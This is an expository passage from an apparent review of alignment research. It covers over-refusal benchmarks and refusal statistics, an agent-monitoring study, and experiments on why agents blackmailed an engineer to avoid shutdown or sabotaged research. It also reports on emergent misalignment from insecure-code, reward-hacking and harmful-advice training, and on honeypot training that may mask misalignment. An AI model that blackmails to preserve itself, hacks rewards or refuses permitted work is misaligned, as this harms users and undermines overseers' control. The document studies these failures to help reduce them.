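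Researchers began building tests for over-refusal in 2023. XSTest, an early and widely used test, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). Its over-refusal score is the share of the safe prompts that a model refuses. OR-Bench followed in 2024. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it as covering ten sensitive categories and sorting replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. The indirect category is useful because a model can avoid a question without openly declining it.

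These older tests have become less informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six models on thousands of prompts from existing collections in August 2026 and found that the models now rarely fail the classic over-refusal tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new harmless questions near the boundary, found no clear relationship between its results and XSTest scores. A model can therefore do well on XSTest and still refuse many new harmless questions.

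### Over-refusal in current models

A current model's measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the test contains. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, mainly on topics close to chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a rate of 0.08% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. But Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench, a test of biology research questions, according to the test's public leaderboard.

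*RefusalBench* (2026) builds its harmless prompts from a database of human drug targets and its riskier ones from proteins linked to pathogens. The paper argues that no shared evidence supported developers' claims that over-refusal was falling in scientific fields. The table shows refusal rates for some of the models tested. Dual-use prompts are those whose answers could be used for legitimate research or to cause serious harm.

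| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. In SSP-Bench, the correlation between the two was 0.84 across models. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless boundary questions. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Grok 4.20 refused most dual-use prompts and very few harmless ones.

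Over-refusal appears to be concentrated near the situations that developers test for harm, and seems much less common with ordinary requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of these prompts may have been harmful, so the over-refusal rates are probably lower. Beam had been less willing to answer harmless requests related to safety categories, but this caution did not extend to general use.

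For the newest Claude models, many refusals come from a separate filter. Jordan logged a provider's filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because nothing a user says next can lift a block. Only the model's own refusals measure its learned values, although users get no answer in either case. Anthropic reports that, in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

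Filters can also block work that has little to do with safety. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate text-based environments. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the benchmark's items and Opus 5 refused 64%, while the later Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused 41%. More than 99% of these refusals carried a notice about prohibited cybersecurity content. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a gamble and a certain payoff. In one task, 89% of requests to Opus 5.5 failed when the gamble was listed first, compared with 1% when the certain payoff was. The earlier Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of these tasks.

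Some of this caution is deliberate. Developers may accept blocking legitimate biologists in order to make a weapon harder to build. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had reported very low over-refusal for the same model, but it used prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, so the two findings are compatible. It is impossible to tell from a refusal rate alone whether a developer chose the caution or it came from one-sided data.

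### Pairing each harmful example with a harmless twin

A benign twin is a harmless example that matches a harmful one as closely as possible, so that only the remaining difference can explain their different labels. Vidgen and colleagues created such pairs for hate speech by having annotators make small edits that reversed an entry's correct label.

In the earlier reward model example, comparisons on harmful requests established only that a + b = 3, where a is the score for refusing any request and b is the extra score for refusing a harmful one. If the developer adds harmless twins of these requests, on which people prefer compliance by 3 points, then a must be −3 and b must be 6. The model can no longer fit the data by favouring refusal everywhere, and has to use whatever distinguishes each harmful request from its twin.

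Pairing requests that a model should refuse with related ones that it should answer also makes for better tests. *Safety for Whom?* uses 1,539 of each and reports the refusal rate for each group separately, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first group and the worst possible score on the second.

Developers can also counter over-refusal without exact twins. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds harmless prompts to reinforcement learning and rewards the model for answering them. The reward is the average of a general quality score and a second model's judgement of whether the reply was a refusal. This is easier than writing twins, but it protects only the kinds of harmless request the developer includes.

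### Red teaming that looks for its own gaps

Red teaming can widen coverage if its organisers keep track of what is missing. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The monitor reads each action an agent proposes and decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Gu and colleagues classified every violation in their training data by the rule broken (12 categories), the agent's error (10), the resulting harm (10) and the source of the pressure to misbehave (8).

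The team then used GPT-5.6 to write 512 new violations over three rounds. Of these, 328 were disagreement-driven, targeting situations where the monitor had missed a violation or raised a false alarm. The other 184 targeted categories with too few examples, whether or not the monitor had failed there.

Every new violation came with a benign record that is identical up to the step where the violation occurs. At that step one detail differs, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. An alarm on any earlier step would be wrong for both records, so the monitor has to judge the action itself rather than rely on a suspicious setting.

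The new data changed the mix of violations. The share involving reporting faults, in which an agent misstates or omits something important about its work, grew 7.9 times. The share involving mistakes about the current state of a task grew 3.6 times, and the share in which pressure came from the agent's stored memory grew 2.7 times. Violations prompted by the user's request, the focus of ordinary red teaming, became a smaller part of the total. Because these figures are ratios of shares, a category that grew 7.9 times could still be small, rising from 0.5% to about 4%, for example.

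Gu and colleagues report that adding the new data helped the monitor catch more violations while blocking harmless work less often. The tests contained none of the new examples, so the results are better evidence than a test on the same kind of data would be.

A test without harmless cases can miss most of a model's improvement. A separate comparison used 327 pairs of safe and unsafe records of the same tasks, taken from existing benchmarks. The original model, before training, flagged 91% of the unsafe records and cleared 43% of the safe ones. The final monitor flagged 92% of the unsafe records, almost no change, but cleared 83% of the safe ones.

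The categories for environmental harm and for violations caused by following a faulty policy stayed almost empty despite the search for gaps. The design of the scenarios may explain both. None of the 12 subject areas, which included finance, healthcare and public services, focused on the environment. Each scenario also began with an access policy that the agent was supposed to obey, which made it unlikely that the policy itself would be wrong.

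Gu and colleagues could see these two gaps because their lists had a category for each. A kind of harm missing from the lists would not show up as an empty category, and neither the search for gaps nor the benign twins would produce examples of it.

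## How models behave where no alignment data was gathered

However well developers search for gaps, a model will meet situations that nobody thought to put in its alignment data. For example, a chat assistant may have learned not to help users spy on a partner. If a company then gives it access to an office mailbox, it may find evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage.

The model may extend what it learned and treat these private messages with the same care. It may fall back on habits from pretraining and act like the AI characters in the stories it learned from. Or it may generalize from an accidental feature of the data. If every harmful act in training began with a user's request, the model may have learned to look for harm only in what users ask for, and so may miss it here because no user asked for this.

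The same behaviour can fit more than one of these explanations. A model that uses the affair as leverage may be following old stories or may be checking only users' requests. Researchers can tell the explanations apart only by changing the earlier training while keeping the alignment data fixed, or the reverse.

### Chat data and AI agents

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes misbehaved badly when they acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why the Claude 4 models did this. They considered three possible causes:

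- The alignment training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
- Training for other abilities had affected the model's conduct.
- The alignment data had a gap, where the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that a gap in Claude 4's alignment data was largely responsible, since the vast majority of that data came from ordinary chat and contained no tool use.

In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved fairly often under its own name and much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This suggests that alignment training had partly attached good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that other names brought out AI characters learned in pretraining.

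The team then changed what the model had learned about how AIs behave, without changing its alignment data. They trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of fiction in which AIs acted in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. After the same chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories were not written to cover blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

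Kutasov and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour, which they take as evidence against the other two causes. This is good evidence against the idea that alignment training rewarded blackmail, but weaker evidence against the idea that training for other abilities contributed, because these runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness.

The gap came from gathering data in chat settings, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Kutasov and colleagues do not show that disagreement-driven selection caused it, and a random sample of chat conversations would have left the same gap.

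### What each repair achieved

The obvious fix was to train on cases like the test. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give an AI agent a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

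Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The team believes this model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on how an agent should behave. If so, the gap affected both the policy and the model used to evaluate it.

Next, the team changed how the assistant resisted. While generating replies, they added instructions, such as one to work openly within established rules, then removed them before training. The replies now discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just resisting the temptation. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

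In the most efficient dataset, users, rather than the AI, faced the dilemmas. They described situations in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. This dataset matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 of the data.

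| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant resists and gives reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

This success depended far more on the quality of the replies than on the choice of topic. Claude wrote each piece of advice in two steps, first drafting a reply and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the team skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, which was little better than before training.

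Separate experiments used documents instead of conversations. The team generated articles, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution, and added stories about AIs behaving well. A large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because the experiments started from a different model and measured only blackmail. Earlier, adding about 12,000 stories that showed good judgement and emotional balance reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using only the documents about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emotional content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

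Finally, the team made the settings for reinforcement learning more varied. The original tasks mostly consisted of a harmful user request with short developer instructions or none. The new versions kept the request but added longer, more complicated instructions and a list of tools, none of which helped with the task. The model then improved faster on the honeypot tests. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it suggests that the original training had partly tied good behaviour to a simple chat format.

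### Which repairs reached other situations

Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots nearly eliminated misbehaviour on tests that resembled the honeypots, but did not reduce it in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Training on advice about users' dilemmas did generalise to other situations. On an older version of the audit, the model trained this way had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on honeypots. The constitutional documents, combined with fine-tuning on good replies, improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. The published comparison for the more varied settings covers only the honeypot tests.

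Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the newer kinds of data. These models differ in other ways too, so the experiments are better evidence.

The honeypot repair closely resembles disagreement-driven curation, although such curation did not create the original gap. The team found a failure, collected cases like it and trained on the right answers. Results improved on the kind of case that people had collected, as they did when Dinan and colleagues retrained an offensive-language filter on its failures. A developer who measured only those cases would have thought the problem was solved.

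### The same preferences, two different values

When Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's expectations, its behaviour improved. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that earlier training can determine what a model learns from its alignment data. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents about the values it should have.

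In the main demonstration, the fine-tuning data were conversations expressing opinions about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. The first copy then preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

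Both models started from the same base model and were trained on the same cheese data, so neither can explain this difference, which held across four training runs. The documents must therefore have determined which value each model took from the data. The cheese data alone did not determine the value, much as comparisons on harmful requests alone did not determine how the reward model in the earlier example would score refusals of harmless requests.

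The cheese data still had an effect, since models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the intended value less strongly. Training on the preferences seems to have taught the model to act on a value that the documents only described.

This is a deliberately simple case, with a small model and documents written to explain the preferences in the data. In ordinary training, pretraining text supplies the explanation without anyone choosing it. A developer who sees a model express the right preferences on every question in the data still can't tell which value the model will apply to other questions.

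Li and colleagues also tested the method on agents that discover they may be replaced and can harm someone to prevent it. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers.

| Model | No added training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misbehaviour. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. The test was closer to the training data than its format suggests, because the documents discussed self-preservation and explained why fear of termination leads to bad judgement, although they didn't include demonstrations.

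More fine-tuning data could also close the gap. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3-32B approached zero misbehaviour even without the documents, as long as the examples included written reasoning. With the documents, it needed about a tenth as many examples to reach the same level of misbehaviour.

A further experiment compared ways of writing the specification. When the documents only stated five rules, the Qwen2.5 model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the reasons for the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding detailed sub-rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%. Explanations seem to prevent this reinterpretation better than extra detail does.

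### Narrow training with broad effects

The researchers in these experiments wanted training to generalize to new situations and often had to work for it, but harmful training can generalize with little effort. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers now use the paper's title for any case where narrow harmful training has broad effects.

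The training examples need not look harmful. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) summarises work by a later team that trained GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designer intended. The team had filtered all harmful behaviour from the examples, but the model still became misaligned more broadly.

Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in reward models. They fine-tuned two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, each on just 1,000 new preference pairs. Every pair contained one reply with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and the harmful reply was marked as better. In one medical pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound advice is to have the child seen that day, and the harmful advice is that a visit is usually unnecessary.

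The training pairs covered either medicine or finance, but the tests covered eight fields. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful reply higher. The last row is a control, in which both replies were medically sound and the label marked the politer one as better.

| Fine-tuning data | Medical | Financial | Legal | Relationships | All eight fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
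| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful medical advice | 99% | 83% | 97% | 55% | 88% |
| Harmful financial advice | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Politer medical advice | 22% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 10% |

A general benchmark would have given only a weak warning. The two harmful versions lost about five points overall on RewardBench 2 but still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based reward model.

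On open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the reward models preferred the harmful reply 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. On the benchmark's safety questions, they lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy but still usually chose the safe reply. They seem to have learned to prefer bad advice that sounds plausible, but not harmful replies in general.

These pairs are also an extreme case of training on contradictions. The original reward model had preferred the sound reply in every test pair, so it probably disagreed with nearly every new label. Oh and colleagues similarly found that training only on overruled cases could nearly reverse a reward model's choices. But Puri and Prakash used deliberately wrong labels. Their result shows how far 1,000 one-sided examples can move a reward model, but honest corrections might not spread in the same way.

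An altered reward model also may not produce a harmful policy. Puri and Prakash did not test this, because they did not train a policy on the reward model's scores, but they did fine-tune the underlying chat models directly on the same advice. After supervised fine-tuning, 1.2 to 8% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. After DPO, none of 800 answers were, although DPO had made the Llama model assign more probability to harmful advice.

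### A side effect of politeness

The politeness control is the most direct evidence here of a model extending an accidental feature. Nobody marked harmful advice as better, yet the reward model came to prefer it in 10% of pairs. The share was about 19% when Puri and Prakash updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set.

One tentative explanation is that the reward model had learned to favour warm, vague reassurance. The politer replies tended to be less specific. In a pair about afternoon headaches, for example, the polite reply sympathised and suggested drinking water, while the other mentioned caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. The harmful replies in the tests were often the more reassuring ones, so a reward model with this preference would sometimes choose them.

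Alternatively, narrow training may simply have made the reward model worse at telling good advice from bad. In the control, the average lead of sound replies over harmful ones fell from 37 points to 3. Some of this drop is a change of scale, because all the scores moved closer together. But the lead also fell relative to its spread, from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. If the leads were normally distributed, an average of 1.3 standard deviations would produce about 9% wrong choices. That calculation fits both explanations. Testing the control on pairs with equally reassuring replies would help to distinguish them.

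On the open-ended questions, the control preferred the harmful reply in only 0.1% of pairs, so the side effect did not appear in every kind of situation. Over-refusal may be a more common example of the same outcome, if models have learned to react to alarming words that happened to accompany harmful requests in training.

### Narrow training that spreads good behaviour

Good behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote training conversations for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all on standard data.

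The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

For a stricter test, the team limited the new conversations to health. The model improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and reward hacking in code. A version trained without health or science conversations also improved on health tests. The gains therefore did not require the training and tests to share a subject.

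Training aimed at known failures can also work beyond the tests used to develop it, which bears more directly on disagreement-driven curation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks without reducing the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

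This is good evidence that a search guided by failures can produce a fix that works beyond the original test. But the held-out tests still measured failures that the researchers had already defined, so they provide less evidence about values nobody had thought to measure.

### What decides how far training reaches

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the update, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

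Broad average gains and narrow changes can occur together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.11 between alignment tests, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order. So a model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another, even though the tests have something in common.

Transfer depends partly on how easily a model can learn an exception. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), as described by Puri and Prakash, found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one field if a KL penalty keeps its behaviour elsewhere in place. Without that penalty, training tends towards general misbehaviour, because the general solution fits the training data better for the same size of change to the model's parameters. The general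 solution is also more robust to small disturbances.

The same reasoning may explain why the model learned so little from honeypots. A model that already behaves well in most conversations can fit the honeypot data by learning a small exception, such as never misbehaving when a scenario looks like a test. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain the good results on similar tests and the poor ones on the audit.

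*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different explanation. It argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example then matters for what it reveals about that character. For example, a character who confidently gives dangerous medical advice would probably give bad legal advice too. Many characters would turn down one obvious chance to blackmail an engineer, but fewer would explain carefully why it is wrong, so the explanation reveals more.

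This view fits the large effect of adding reasons. It also suggests that good training could change a model's behaviour in some contexts and not in others, if the model learns facts about Claude without fully adopting the character. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

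Characters are probably only part of the explanation. In Puri and Prakash's tests, harmful preferences spread more completely through reward models than through chat models, even though a reward model only scores replies that others have written. The tests measured the two differently, using scores for reward models and the probability of each reply for chat models, but the result suggests that shared internal features can spread a preference even when the model plays no character.

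Varied data seems to help, but the health-only experiment shows that it need not cover many subjects. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, reasons and better-written replies made the largest measured difference. The effects of their training on documents, good replies and varied settings also added to one another.

### Choosing what to train on when training spreads

How far training generalises also affects which situations a developer should train on. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses this choice with an economic model. A principal wants an agent to act well but can train it only in some situations. The agent acts as trained in those situations and elsewhere follows its own bias, which training has partly changed.

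Suppose the agent starts with a bias of 1 in every situation, and the principal wants it to be 0. The principal can train the agent in half of all situations, and the loss in each situation is the square of the error. In the untrained half, the bias ends up halfway between 1 and the level taught in training. Teaching exactly 0 leaves a bias of 0.5 in the untrained half and an average loss of 0.125. Teaching −0.2 causes a small error in the trained half but reduces the bias elsewhere to 0.4, so the average loss falls to 0.10. Gao and Wolitzky prove that this kind of over-correction is part of optimal training in their main model.

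The benefit depends on the model having a similar bias in the untrained situations. Disagreement-driven curation picks situations where the model errs most, so the model's errors elsewhere will usually be smaller. A correction large enough for the selected cases can overshoot if it spreads at full strength to situations where the model was already right.

Gao and Wolitzky also ask when a principal can safely choose training situations one by one, ignoring effects on the rest. This greedy approach is optimal if the agent's bias can take any form, because generalisation then has no value. It is nearly optimal if only a small share of situations can be trained, although the principal must still over-correct the agent. Otherwise, the best choice takes untrained situations into account. A principal who judges training by a more pessimistic standard may do better to correct the agent only partly,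 or not to train it at all.

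## What surveys and samples of real use show

Surveys can show what people want from a model, and samples of real conversations can show how often the model falls short. A developer needs to know both to choose training situations well. Some survey and sampling projects also look for disagreement, either between the public and a company's written rules or between different models.

### Comparing public opinion with OpenAI's rules

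OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people that tested how far the public agrees with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts rather than the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably differ about the best reply. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies, three written by a model to represent different opinions and one from GPT-4o, and explained their choices.

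OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and asked it to rank the same replies according to the document. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends partly on the ranker. Another model might interpret the same rules differently, as OpenAI acknowledges. GPT-5 Thinking had also been trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured replies that people like even where the Model Spec does not settle which reply is better.

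The company used two methods to propose changes to the Model Spec based on the largest gaps. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and suggested changes. The ranker then applied the changed spec, and the team selected the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

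Proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one adopted change, which replaced permission for "general persuasive political content" with permission for political content aimed at "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them.

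OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals with considerable public support. It rejected political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It postponed erotica for consenting adults, which it supports in principle, until it had better safeguards. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI still commits to preventing "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

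The rejected proposal on political content shows why the public can disagree with a rule without the rule being wrong. Participants judged one reply at a time, and a persuasive message for one reader may look harmless even if people might object to a service that writes a different message for each of a million voters.

### What the largest gaps leave unexamined

OpenAI based the survey's prompts on 12 principles in the Model Spec that it thought people could plausibly disagree about. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether the public agrees with the principles OpenAI considered uncontroversial.

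Rankings also compare the four replies only with one another. If all four lectured the user, participants and the ranker could agree on the order even if every participant disliked the lecturing. Participants could object in writing, but the search for changes started from the largest gaps, so objections in cases without a gap were less likely to lead to proposals.

A high average agreement rate can hide a group with different views. If 90% of participants agreed with the ranker 85% of the time and the other 10% agreed 35% of the time, the average would be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for later research. A question that split participants evenly would therefore be unlikely to lead to a proposal, however strongly both sides felt.

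A change written to resolve one disagreement also applies to cases where people already agreed with the rules. Testing each proposed change against all the rankings would reveal new conflicts, but only on the surveyed prompts. Even if people agreed completely with the Model Spec, that would not show that a model follows it.

### Recording the reasons for a preference

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides data from the same survey on why participants preferred some replies. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria, each describing a possible feature of a reply, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. After the team removed unclear or irrelevant entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

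The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average gave positive ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to explaining the relevant Islamic context. The full version contains both criteria and the shorter one contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

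To test the criteria, the team asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, the typical participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the combined ranking of all participants for about 75% of pairs.

The two versions of the dataset did almost equally well on both measures, so removing the conflicting criteria had little effect on predicting preferences overall. The measures do not show whether predictions got worse for people with less common views, because both average over everyone.

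Keeping every criterion creates a different problem, which is deciding how much each one counts. In the full version, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10 points. This rule protects unusual views, but it can give one careless entry as much influence as the considered opinion of 16 people.

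CoVal improves on a bare ranking because a developer can read the criteria and reject those that seem wrong, but it has the same coverage as the original survey. Hitzig and colleagues caution that about 1,000 participants and 1,000 prompts cannot support strong claims about what people in general want.

### Disagreement between models

When written rules are unclear, models trained on them may behave differently from one another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to search for problems in the Model Spec. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests that brought each pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants to tell a company's board that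 moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered 300,000 requests. Claude Opus 4 scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of two values. The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value, whichever was larger. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

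The team then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, an answer fails if the judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was ambiguous.

| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
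| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The contrast was larger when the team sampled requests by their level of disagreement. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

If models give very different answers and none of them complies with the Model Spec, its rules may conflict. For example, when a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could be dangerous, refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, and helping breaks the safety rules. In other cases, every answer complied even though some were clearly more useful. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The Model Spec did not distinguish between these refusals.

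The search also found over-refusal. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed about many harmless biology requests, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology, because a separate filter blocked Opus 4's answers. In another case, larger models refused to write Rust code that used "unsafe", a standard feature of the language, while smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless.

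These results are good evidence that disagreement can point to unclear rules. The exact failure rates are less reliable. Any two judges agreed on only 68 to 77% of the answers, often because they interpreted the Model Spec differently.

A search for disagreement also misses failures that models share. For example, it would have skipped a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, because all the OpenAI models refused to write it. Zhang and colleagues consider these refusals a breach of the Model Spec, under which models should present perspectives from across the range of opinion.

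Shared failures on requests where the models behave alike could outnumber those on requests where they disagree. If 95% of requests resembled those with the least disagreement and 5% resembled those with the most, then out of 100,000 requests, all five models would fail on 665 of the low-disagreement ones and 485 of the high-disagreement ones.

The dataset also has too few requests involving serious biological or chemical dangers, because the models that generated the requests refused to write many of the riskiest ones.

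### Why collected failures cannot show how common failure is

Suppose a red team picks 100 prompts by hand and the model fails on 50 of them. If prompts like these make up a fifth of real requests, and the model handles all other requests correctly, it fails on 1 request in 10. With the same test result, it fails on 1 in 100,000 if such prompts make up 1 request in 50,000.

To estimate the real rate, a developer must know how common such prompts are and how often the model fails on everything else. Picking another 1,000 prompts by hand would provide neither number. The 50% also depends on how hard the red team tried, since more persistent testers would have found a higher share of failures.

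Bowman argues in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that when a dataset is built entirely from one model's failures, that model scores zero by design and similar models also score badly. A ranking based on such a test therefore partly reflects which model the dataset's writers chose to fool. This fits the study by Phang and colleagues, in which rankings changed with the choice of filter.

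Bowman argues that the scores are also meaningless on their own. Everyone makes some mistakes or debatable judgements, so a tester could collect a person's errors and build a test on which that person scores zero, but nobody would conclude that the person could not understand language. Bowman worries that researchers will use such scores to claim that models are less capable than they are. People who run these systems may then stop trusting researchers' other warnings.

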